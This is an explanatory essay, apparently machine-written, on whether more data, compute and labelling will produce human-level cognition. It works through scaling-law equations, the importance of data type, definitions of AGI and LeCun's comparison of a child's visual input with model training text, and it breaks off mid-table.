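# Will more data, compute and labelling produce human-level cognition, and does the type of data matter?

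## The claim and what its words mean

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples, not from rules written by a programmer. Since about 2020, companies have trained ever larger networks, mainly on text, and these systems now write prose and code, solve mathematical problems and answer questions about pictures. Some researchers hold that such systems will reach human-level cognition once they get enough data, computing power and human labelling. Others hold that the type of data decides the outcome, and that a model trained on only one type, such as text, will stay limited however large it grows.

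The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what "human-level" means. A car that drives itself well after hundreds of lifetimes of practice meets the standard if the term refers only to performance, but falls short if it also requires learning from about as much practice as a person needs.

### How a network learns

A network contains a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Before training they are random, so the output is noise. Training changes them little by little until the output fits the data.

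A language model works on tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. (In a picture, a token is a small patch.) If the training text contains the sentence "She put the kettle on the stove", the network receives everything up to the last "the" and outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. It might give 0.10 to "table", 0.05 to "stove" and tiny amounts to thousands of others. The training program then computes the loss, which measures how bad the prediction was. For one token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct token, here "stove", so it is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. A probability of 0.5 would have given a loss of about 0.7. The program then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would have lowered the loss, moves each one a tiny step in that direction, and repeats the process on more text.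 Researchers usually report the average loss on text the network has never seen, because a low loss on its training text may only reflect memorising.

In self-supervised learning, the model learns to predict hidden parts of the data, so nobody has to label the right answers by hand. This makes up most of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. In post-training, developers train the model further on demonstrations written by people, people's preferences between two answers, or the model's own attempts at problems, graded by a person or an automatic checker. Training on graded attempts is called reinforcement learning. Developers usually freeze the parameters after post-training, so what a user tells the model in conversation does not change them.

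Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) argues that learning to predict the next token can produce cognition, and many optimists still rely on its argument. A small network can lower its loss on sums by memorising them, and it can probably store tens of thousands of additions in the space that a general procedure for adding would take up. But the web contains far more arithmetic than that, and with enough text, the most compact way to predict all the sums is to add. The argument is not a proof, and it also implies that if a network learns only what its data force it to learn, the content of the data matters a great deal.

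### The three inputs

Data are the records that the model learns from. Labels are human judgements attached to those records, from the name of an object in a photo to an expert's grade for an essay, and producing them takes people's time in a way that raw text does not. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run the model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). GPT-3, a language model OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, and Branwen puts its training compute at 3,640 petaflop/s-days. That is a million billion operations a second for 3,640 days, or roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

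Training methods improve while the inputs grow. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, estimates that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute, investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three. The product is a little over eleven, which the report rounds down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". The first two factors are inputs in the ordinary sense, but better algorithms are a change of method. Most of the gain from algorithms came from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs, so a fair reading of "present methods" includes gradual improvements and excludes only a new principle of learning.

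### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strong form of the optimistic claim is that present methods will produce human-level cognition if they are given more data, compute and labelling. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, came close to this when he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still holds a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017. It says that clever techniques matter little and that about seven things matter a lot: compute, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of data, the length of training, a training goal that keeps working at any scale, and two technical measures that keep the calculation numerically stable.

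Breadth of data is on that list, which narrows the dispute. Amodei's example is GPT-1, an early OpenAI model trained on about a billion words of fiction. As it got better at predicting fiction, it improved little on other kinds of text. Only GPT-2, which was trained on a wide scrape of web pages, began to generalise. So even a firm believer in scale thinks the choice of data matters. The open question is whether sufficiently broad text, with code and graded practice added, can replace sight, touch and action.

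The weak form of the claim is that more inputs are necessary and will get most of the way to human-level cognition, but that something else may also be needed. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, once told Patel that better large models were "necessary, but probably insufficient". In December 2025 he gave both forms in one answer, saying that scaling would be at the least a key component of the final system and could be "the entirety" of it, according to The Hans India's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Backs Maximum AI Scaling in the Race to AGI*. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he has since listed continuous learning from new experience, memory and consistent reasoning among the unsolved ingredients. The weak claim is much easier to defend because it would still be true if almost any missing ingredient were discovered, so evidence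 for it is not evidence for the strong claim.

The optimistic view has older roots, but two essays gave it its usual form. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing compute beat methods that build in human knowledge. His examples were Go, speech recognition, computer vision and chess, where massive search defeated the world champion in 1997. A year later, Branwen applied the same idea to GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, without task-specific training. He proposed that intelligence may be nothing more than simple units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences at a large enough scale. He took the fact that GPT-3 had learned from "a single impoverished modality" as a sign of how much room for improvement was left.

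Neither essay says that text is enough. Branwen's formula includes "diverse experiences". Sutton's lesson is about search and learning in general, and part of his evidence comes from Go programs that learned by playing against themselves. He ended by asking for systems that can discover things as people do, instead of systems that contain what people have discovered. He has since come to doubt language models. In Patel's paraphrase, which may not match Sutton's wording, he objects that a true human-like learner would not need purpose-built practice environments to learn a spreadsheet program.

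### The rival claim

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him alongside Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks the age of scaling has given way to a new age of research. Sutskever's remark is about the need for new ideas and mentions no type of data, so it doesn't support the view that data type sets the limit. LeCun's position supports that view only in part. He wants models that learn from sights and sounds and from the results of their own actions, but he also wants a different architecture, one that predicts a compressed description of a scene instead of every word or pixel.

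Other proposed gaps have no clear link to data. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) treats scaling models and data as one pathway to further progress and shifts of technological paradigm as another. According to *Что будет после AGI* (2026), which summarises that essay, present systems still have limits in continual learning, modelling the world, making decisions and forming new concepts, and researchers have not agreed whether existing architectures can overcome them.

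The remaining claim is that, if the method stays fixed, the type of data limits what the model can do. In the absolute version, text might lack some information entirely, such as how a stuck jar lid feels just before it gives, so more text would never help with a skill that depends on it. In the practical version, text might contain so little of the information that a model would need more text than people have ever written. More text would then help, but too slowly to matter, though a better algorithm could change that.

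### What counts as a type of data

The most familiar difference between types of data is modality, the channel a record comes through (language, vision, sound or touch). But a model also learns different things from prose and computer code, though both are text. Fiction and the wider web, which Amodei contrasts, are also both text but differ in subject matter.

Pairing is distinct from modality. A set of a million photographs contains the same pictures with or without captions, but only the captioned version links words to what they refer to. An experiment that adds captioned images to a text model's training data therefore changes both modality and pairing, and a gain could come from either.

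Data from watching others act also differs from data a learner gathers by acting itself. Suppose a learner studies recordings of a driver who slows before a hidden bend because she knows the road. The recordings don't show what she knew, so the learner may conclude that drivers slow because of a hedge that happens to stand there. A learner that drives for itself soon finds out that hedges are no reason to slow down. Genewein and colleagues note in a brief aside that observing someone else, however much, can be causally insufficient for learning to make decisions.

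These differences are independent of one another. Video provides images and sound, but a model trained on recordings still only observes. A language model can learn from the results of its own actions while using only text, for example by writing programs, running them and learning from the failures. A model described as "trained on text" may therefore have done more than read.

### Three senses of human-level cognition

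Driving shows how much the meanings differ. The Transformer article reports that its writer had to log 50 supervised hours of driving in Florida to be eligible for a licence, and that those hours were enough to pass the test. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation.

If human level means *matching people's scores on tasks*, it doesn't matter how much practice a system needed. A car that drives as safely as a person has reached human level at driving, but not at other tasks, such as writing an article.

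If the measure is *learning as much from as little experience*, the car fails badly. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the teenager's 50 hours come to 1,500 miles, and the car has driven more than 130,000 times as far, not counting simulated miles. This comparison understates the teenager's experience, because she had already spent some sixteen years seeing and moving, with a brain shaped by evolution. Amodei makes a similar argument when he places pretraining somewhere between human evolution and human learning, since a language model starts from random parameters and a baby does not. He concedes that it is a puzzle why models need trillions of tokens when people never see trillions of words, but guesses that it does not matter. That guess is reasonable if the question is what the finished system can do, but it does not address whether the machine learns as people do. Amodei's better reply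 is that a finished model adapts quickly to new material in its prompt, so it may learn slowly in training and fast in use.

"Human-level cognition" could also mean *processing information as people do*. A Waymo can drive in inexplicable circles, a mistake few people would make. Such errors suggest, but don't prove, that it processes information differently. Sutton recalls that chess researchers made the same complaint in 1997. They correctly objected that people don't play by brute-force search, though that method had won the match.

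### Definitions by faculty

Much of the published debate uses the term AGI, artificial general intelligence, and recent definitions break it into separate mental faculties. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew up by finding which test scores rise and fall together. It gives ten domains, each worth 10 per cent:

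- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them
- vision
- hearing
- speed

GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) 57 per cent, and both got zero for storing new memories. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the abilities equally. A system that scores 90 per cent on speed and zero on memory storage still gets nine points for speed, although one may doubt that a system which retains nothing is generally intelligent at all. The zero is visible in the profile of individual scores but not in the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads the definition as requiring parity across the full profile, which somewhat weakens the objection.

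In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a different set of ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report the share of people the system outperforms on each faculty. They do not think existing tests are good enough for this. The gaps are large in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, opened a public contest to fill them.

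Both frameworks measure human level by whether a system's scores match people's. Burnell and colleagues say they assess what a system accomplishes, not how. Both frameworks test whether a system can learn or remember something new, but neither accounts for the experience used to train it.

The definition of AGI also partly decides whether the type of data matters. Hendrycks and colleagues give vision and hearing 20 of the 100 points in their scheme, so a text-only model cannot reach AGI by their definition, however large it is. They deliberately leave out touch and motor skills, while Burnell and colleagues list motor movements among the outputs that a system may have to produce. Hassabis's standard is the full cognitive range of the human brain, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Genewein and colleagues require only the level of the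 median person on most cognitive tasks, which a text model could conceivably reach without being trained on images.

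## Scaling laws: what they predict and what they leave out

When developers make a language model larger and train it on more text, its loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, falls along a smooth curve. A scaling law is an equation that describes such a curve. Developers can use the results of many small models to estimate how well a very large one will predict text before paying to train it. Optimists about scale extend the curve and argue that models will reach human-level cognition somewhere along it.

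### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. Nearly all were transformers, the design behind most current language models. The training text, about 23 billion tokens, came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. Loss fell as a power law in each of three factors, the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute, as long as the other two did not limit the improvement. In a power law like this, each doubling of the input shrinks the result by the same proportion, and doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5 per cent whether the model was small or large.

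Changing a network's proportions, for example making it deeper and narrower, had little effect. Larger models also reached a given loss after fewer tokens. Larger models therefore learn more from the same amount of experience, which is one of the senses of "human-level".

These findings implied that developers should spend extra compute mainly on model size. With ten times more compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times more text. Builders of large models did much the same. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was much larger than GPT-3, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

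Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the training schedule. Training programs usually make smaller adjustments to the model towards the end of a run, following a schedule fixed in advance. Kaplan and colleagues had used a schedule of the same length for every model, so a model measured partway through a run performed worse than it would have if the run had been planned to end at that point. Most of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained were also much smaller.

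To test the new advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test. Loss still fell smoothly with scale, but for two years the field had drawn the wrong conclusion from this trend about how much data to use.

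### The formula and a worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their results in one equation:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, averaged over tokens of text like the training text.
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have. It corresponds to the entropy of natural text, meaning how unpredictable text is in itself. Nobody can be sure whether "She put the kettle on the" will end in "stove" or "table".
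- A/N^α is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters.
- B/D^β is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text.
- A and B set the size of the two penalties, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink.

N and D determine compute, so it does not appear separately. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, or about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for Chinchilla.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the penalty for size is 406.4 ÷ (70 billion)^0.34, or about 0.083, and the penalty for data is about 0.163. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. With ten times the data, the data penalty falls to about 0.086 and the predicted loss to about 1.86.

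A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14 per cent. Ten times as much text raises that to nearly 16 per cent, and at the floor, E, it would be about 18 per cent. These look like small gains for a great deal of text. Halving the data penalty takes about 12 times as much text, and halving it again takes 12 times as much as that.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues checked the constants. They recovered 240 of the original results from the position and colour of the dots in a published figure, and found that the equation with its published constants fitted them badly. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding β to two decimal places had made the fit worse. The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

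| Model and data | Loss, published constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 70 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 1.86 | 1.93 |
| 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Floor (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The original and corrected equations make nearly the same prediction for Chinchilla itself but differ more at larger scales. With the corrected constants, ten times more text brings only a little over half the improvement the original equation predicted, and the loss is already closer to the lowest value the equation allows. The main practical advice still holds, because the corrected equation recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, whereas the faulty fit implied about 70.

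### The argument from extrapolation

In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) set out the optimists' argument as a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic. The believer's case has three steps.

One argument for scaling is that loss falls predictably as compute increases. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance from models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute, and supporters of scaling see no reason why such a long trend should stop now.

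A lower loss requires a better model of whatever produced the text, which extends Branwen's point about arithmetic to everything people write about. The believer cites an experiment in which researchers trained a transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. They could then reconstruct the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activations.

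The third step is that new abilities will keep appearing as the loss falls. Patel concluded that a model whose loss reached the floor would be able to automate most cognitive work. He was less sure that anyone could build one. He gave a 70 per cent chance that scaling, with better algorithms and hardware, would produce AGI by 2040, and his main worry was a shortage of data. Amodei had told him that data would probably not be an obstacle, because there are many sources and many ways to generate more.

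The equation leaves out one item on Amodei's "big blob of compute" list, the quality and breadth of data. D counts only tokens, so a trillion tokens of romantic fiction count as much as a trillion tokens drawn from everything people have written. Someone who accepts Amodei's list cannot rely on the equation alone, because it holds quality and breadth fixed.

### How far the curve can be trusted

The first step has held up well within the range researchers have measured. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening, though they noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend among their largest runs but did not include it in their forecasts. Genewein and colleagues call scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, but point to cases where simple laws break down.

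Predictions far outside that range also depend on the choice of equation, because two equations can fit much the same data and still give different predictions beyond it. *Skaling* (2026) tests a law that combines features of Kaplan's and Hoffmann's. The law predicted the most distant results about as well as Hoffmann's when fitted to a full set of training runs, but its error on those results was less than a fifth of Hoffmann's when fitted to a reduced set.

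All this assumes a continuing supply of new text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models on less than one full pass through the data, so their equation describes training on text that is not repeated. Whether enough such text exists is a separate question.

### What a low loss requires

The second step is right about what prediction rewards, but that reward covers only what the text can settle. A recipe might say to knead the dough until it feels a certain way, which some writers call "smooth" and others "elastic". Once a model has learned how often writers use each word, it can't predict the word any better, and the remaining uncertainty is part of E, the floor on the loss. A cook kneading her own dough can feel which word fits. E is therefore a property of the data, and a model could reach it without being able to tell whether any particular dough is ready.

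The Othello experiment is good evidence that a network can recover the hidden state behind a text when the text fully determines that state, as a list of moves determines the position on the board. Mathematics and programming are similar, because a proof or a program is complete on the page. Most descriptions of the physical world leave out a great deal, so the experiment doesn't show how much a network can learn about the world from them, such as what it can learn about a kitchen from recipes.

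No particular value of the loss marks human-level cognition either. Patel's sceptic points out that language models already predict the next token better than people do. They had passed people on this measure by 2023, when GPT-4 still failed at tasks that most adults find easy.

Some evidence suggests that gains on one kind of text carry over to others. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books and Wikipedia, the loss was higher than on web pages by a roughly constant amount, but it fell at about the same rate. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on computer code and got nearly the same balance between model size and amount of data. Both results favour the optimists for text, but they do not cover images or speech, for which researchers fit separate laws.

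### Which abilities arrive

The third step is the weakest, because loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens have little to do with any given ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a long chain of deduction, and a model's probability for the right answer on those tokens rises from 10 to 90 per cent. The loss on those tokens falls by about 2.2, but the average falls by only 0.0002. That is too little to see on a graph, so a model could gain or lack an important skill with almost no sign of it in the loss.

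Small changes in loss can also go with large changes in ability. The published equation gives Gopher a loss of about 1.99, only 0.06 worse than Chinchilla's. Yet on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0. A panel of 73 forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4 per cent by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla appeared. The step from 1.94 to 1.86 may therefore not be trivial.

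The gains were uneven. Chinchilla improved on 51 of the 57 subjects and got worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. On a separate set of 62 tasks, it also got worse on four, including mathematical induction and logical arguments. Differences on single tasks can be noise, and a model trained on more text may have seen more of the test questions. Still, the equation could not have predicted which subjects would improve.

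The main objection to arguing from scaling laws to human-level cognition is that the laws concern how well a model predicts text, while users and employers care about what it can do. Patel's sceptic adds that popular tests of ability mostly measure memory. For example, one MMLU question was about who was president of the United States when Bill Clinton was born, and a model trained on the web could have memorised the answer.

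The believer replies that scores on a broad range of tests have improved as models grew. He adds that the sceptics did not predict this, and that engineers built steam engines long before anyone had a full theory of heat. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that scaling achieves nothing. It is less secure as a forecast, because it relies on a trend in test scores, which is looser than a law about loss and depends on which tests people have chosen to run.

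Attempts to predict an ability from the curve can err in either direction. The sceptic estimated that training an AI to write a convincing scientific paper would take 10³⁵ FLOP. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. Starting from GPT-3, that rate would give roughly 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, about a hundred-millionth of the sceptic's figure. Yet they report that AI has already produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, and the sceptic's estimate did not include the effect of later training on graded attempts. But such a large error suggests that nobody had a reliable way to predict abilities from loss.

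### Why the exponents may come from the data

A scaling law could reflect the learning method, the data or both. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) reviews the theory and describes a leading hypothesis that the laws come from the statistical structure of the data and not from the learning algorithm alone. Natural text and images may contain power laws of their own, which a network picks up as it learns.

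A simplified model shows how this could happen. Suppose that predicting text requires learning very many separate patterns, from common ones such as putting "the" before a noun to rare ones such as a rule of medieval contract law. Suppose also that the kth most common pattern comes up with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a). A network that has learned the n most common patterns still makes errors on the rest, and their frequencies add up to a remaining loss proportional to 1/n^a. If each pattern takes up a fixed number of parameters, the remaining loss is proportional to 1/N^a, where N is the number of parameters in the network.

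Data work a little differently, because the network must see a pattern several times to learn it, which takes more text for rarer patterns. Learning the patterns down to rank n takes an amount of text D proportional to n^(1+a), so the loss falls as 1/D^(a/(1+a)). Both exponents come from a, which is a property of the text and not of the network.

The model is too simple to match the measurements. With the corrected size exponent of 0.348, it predicts a data exponent of about 0.26, while Besiroglu and colleagues found 0.366. But it does show why the mixture of data could matter. A pattern that is extremely rare in text, such as how a full bucket swings when someone carries it, would be far down the list and take an enormous amount of text to learn. In video, the same pattern might be near the top. Changing the data would reorder the list without a new learning method, so the type of data could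 limit what an AI system can do in practice.

Lavie and colleagues warn against treating scaling exponents as laws of nature. Their values can depend on how the network learns and how researchers prepare the data, and the shape of the equation may result from the method used to fit it.

### Changing the data and changing the network

An experiment can separate the two influences by changing one thing at a time. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs on the Line* with more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. They measured each checkpoint's loss on general text and its loss on the correct answers to test questions. Plotting the second loss against the first gives a curve that shows how test performance changes as models get better at predicting general text.

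They then changed the training text, the network design, the model size and several technical settings in turn. Different training text produced a clearly different curve. A larger model or a longer run moved a network further along its curve but barely shifted the curve. Even replacing the transformer with Mamba, which processes sequences very differently, changed the curve little.

Models with the same loss on general text can have different losses on test questions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained one transformer of about 417 million parameters on C4, a broad collection of web pages, and another of the same size on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages. After about 8 billion tokens, both had an average loss of 3.58 across five collections of general text, but on the test questions the C4 model had a loss of 4.78 and the FineWeb-Edu model 4.04. A third model of that size, trained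 on a mixture called the Pile with copyrighted material removed, had the lowest loss of the three on general text, 3.41, but its loss on the test questions was 4.68, higher than the FineWeb-Edu model's.

Whether data is good depends on the ability one wants from the model. The educational pages helped most on MMLU, where the model trained on them had a loss of 2.24, against 5.33 for the model trained on C4. On questions about everyday physical situations, such as how to use household objects, the C4 model had a slightly lower loss (3.76 against 3.96).

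The equation that Mayilvahanan and colleagues fitted can also express the disagreement about data type. It includes a floor for each pair of training data and test, which is the lowest loss that a model trained on that data can reach on that test. If text is enough for some physical skill, the floor is low and scale will bring the model down to it, but if text lacks the information, the floor is high and more text will not help. The disagreement is then about how high the floors are, which researchers could in principle estimate for each skill.

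The study cannot settle that. The team's own models were tiny by current standards, though it also included some public ones, and all the data were text. The team also measured loss on the right answers, which a model can lower without choosing those answers more often. On one set of science questions, a Mamba model's loss fell along the expected curve while its accuracy never rose above chance. The finding that data matter more than design is only about how one kind of loss relates to another, so a better design could still reach a given loss with far less compute.

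### The kind of compute

Scaling laws also use total computation, without distinguishing operations done in parallel from those done in sequence. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that for some problems, the number of operations a machine can do one after another matters more than the total.

They illustrate this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, many squares can be filled in independently, so a hundred people could share the work. In a hard one, each square depends on the one before, so the extra people would have to wait. Both puzzles may need the same total number of operations, but more processors would speed up only the easy one.

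A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and most of the work within each layer happens in parallel. Making the layers wider adds parameters and FLOP but no sequential steps. Theorists have shown that networks with fixed depth, limited numerical precision and width that grows only moderately with the input can solve only problems that can be solved in a short sequence of parallel steps. Liu and colleagues argue that many useful problems can't be solved this way in their general form, including predicting how colliding objects will move and answering hard mathematical questions.

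When a model writes out its reasoning, each new token can build on the ones before it, so a longer answer allows more steps in sequence. The limit therefore applies to a network that must answer in a single pass, and current methods can already get around it. It is still a problem for the strong claim if "more compute" only means wider networks and more training text.

The argument assumes that some problems computers can solve in reasonable time can't be split up in this way. This assumption is widely held in the theory of computation but unproven. The results also concern only the hardest cases, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that most cases in practice may have shortcuts and that an approximate answer may be good enough. For example, a driver can judge where a ball will roll without simulating every bounce.

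Their discussion of video suggests that when a model gets a physical event wrong, the fault may lie in the way it computes and not in the data it has seen. Suppose a ball rolls behind a wall, hits several others out of sight and comes out on the far side. A model that keeps track of the hidden balls needs only a small calculation for each new frame. A model that has lost track of them must work through the whole series of collisions again, and a network of fixed depth may not have enough steps to do it. More video would not necessarily fix this, because training a model to predict the next frame does little to make it retain information about what has gone out of view.

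## How much data people and models receive

Whether a young child receives more data than a language model depends on the unit of measurement. Scaling laws count tokens of text, but a child takes in little language and a great deal of other sensory input. A language model receives several hundred thousand times as many words as a child, while LeCun calculates that a four-year-old has received at least as many bytes through her eyes as the largest models get from text.

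### LeCun's four-year-old

In November 2026, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* reported an interview in which LeCun compared the amount of text used to train AI with the amount of visual data a child receives. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens, and a typical large model trains on about 20 trillion. At three bytes per token, the public text takes up 60 to 90 terabytes (TB, trillions of bytes). A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and her optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, for a total of about 115 TB. LeCun treats both totals as roughly 100 TB and concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

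Yann LeCun used to claim a much larger gap. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, he estimated that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second and that a model's training text contains 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each.

| | March 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 20 TB | 60 to 90 TB |
| Four years of vision | 1,150 TB | 115 TB |
| Vision divided by text | about 58 | 1.3 to 1.9 |

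Most of the change comes from a lower assumed data rate for the optic nerve. In a December 2023 post quoted in Business Today's *‘Humans get a lot smarter than that’*, LeCun assumed 2 million nerve fibres, each carrying about ten bytes a second. His later rate works out at one byte a second per fibre. His text total also rose, because he now assumes more tokens and more bytes per token. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief LeCun says next-gen AI needs emotions to set goals* reports that around the end of 2024 he was already describing the two amounts as about equal.

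*Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) reproduces a written version of LeCun's comparison in which the child receives fifty times as much data as the model. The child's lead is now less than twofold, and another tenfold cut in the optic nerve's estimated data rate would put the child well behind. LeCun's conclusion has stayed the same throughout, which suggests that it never depended much on the ratio.

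### Do the totals show that text is not enough?

Doubling the text would fix a shortage of bytes, so the argument must also assume that visual data contain something text lacks, or that models learn the same things better from visual data than from text.

Much of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment earlier. A participant in the forum thread *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* points out that most visual data never leaves the retina, so LeCun was right to measure at the optic nerve. But the signal in the nerve still contains a lot of repetition. At 2 megabytes a second, a child who stares at her bedroom wall for ten minutes receives 1.2 gigabytes, the same amount of data as 400 million tokens of text, and learns almost nothing from it.

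LeCun thinks the redundancy in video helps, because self-supervised learning works only if the visible parts of the data contain clues about the hidden ones. A model would learn nothing from a list of random numbers. This is a good answer to the claim that redundant data is worthless. But redundancy also makes the number of bytes a poor measure of how much a model or person can learn from video, because the more of a scene they can predict, the less each further byte adds.

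Lex Fridman, who hosts the podcast, raised the related objection that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may hold far more knowledge than a byte of vision. The comparison depends heavily on the unit used. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, assumes that one second of video corresponds to roughly 30 tokens of text. By that rule, a four-year-old's 16,000 hours come to 1.7 billion tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of what LeCun's model is trained on. Epoch's rule and byte counts are both rough conventions.

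LeCun replied to Fridman that language only approximately describes what people perceive and imagine, and that picturing a water bottle after a quarter turn, for example, has nothing to do with words. That seems right for many physical skills, but a reader can learn from one short sentence that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, which a child could not discover in years of watching kettles at sea level. LeCun accepts that language models are strong where language supports reasoning, and names code, mathematics and law as examples in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. The data totals don't show which other skills text can teach.

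People blind from birth are a harder case for LeCun's byte count, because they receive none of the 115 TB, which is all visual. Dwarkesh Patel points out in *The sample efficiency black hole* that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so he doubts that billions of tokens' worth of sensory data are what makes people intelligent. The best defence of LeCun is that a blind child still gets far more than text. She handles objects, bumps into furniture, hears where voices come from and learns what happens when she drops a spoon. This fits LeCun's claim to Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, which could even be simulated. Blind people show that human-level cognition does not require vision, but not whether text could replace all the senses together. Studies comparing blind people's concepts with those of language models address that question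 more directly.

A child also starts with whatever evolution has given her. A newborn foal can stand and walk within hours, when it has seen almost nothing, so it cannot have learned how from visual experience. If human babies also inherit useful structure, then the 115 TB of data a four-year-old has received is only part of the information behind her abilities.

Patel doubts that people inherit much information from evolution. He puts the human genome at about 3 gigabytes, which is too small to hold a pretrained network, since the parameters of a leading model fill terabytes. (Stored efficiently, the genome's 3 billion letters would take only about 750 megabytes, because there are four possible letters and each needs two bits.) He suggests that evolution mainly found good settings and goals for learning, and that the learning itself happens within a lifetime. The genome's size rules out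 a large store of inherited knowledge, but a short set of inherited instructions could still save a great deal of learning, for example by making a baby look at faces.

LeCun's conclusion may still be true, but the byte totals give it little support. They are also for a model trained only on text, while many current systems train on images as well.

### Counting words instead

In the same December 2023 post, LeCun also said that people learn from vastly less data than language models do. This is compatible with his remark about vision, because here he was comparing amounts of text. He said then that a person would need 20,000 years to read a large model's training text, and later raised the figure to 170,000 years at eight hours a day.

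Estimates of how much language a child hears differ about tenfold. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million words a month, or 1.2 to 12 million a year. *Age-Dependent Analysis and Stochastic Generation of Child-Directed Speech* (2024) treats 5 million words as up to a year of a child's input, while *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) uses 10 million words a year. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) uses an older estimate of 30,000 words a day, or about 11 million a year.

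The table compares these rates with a model that is trained on 25 trillion tokens, the middle of LeCun's range. At Epoch AI's average of 0.8 English words per token, that is 20 trillion words.

| Words the child hears | Total by age four | Model's words for each of the child's |
|---|---|---|
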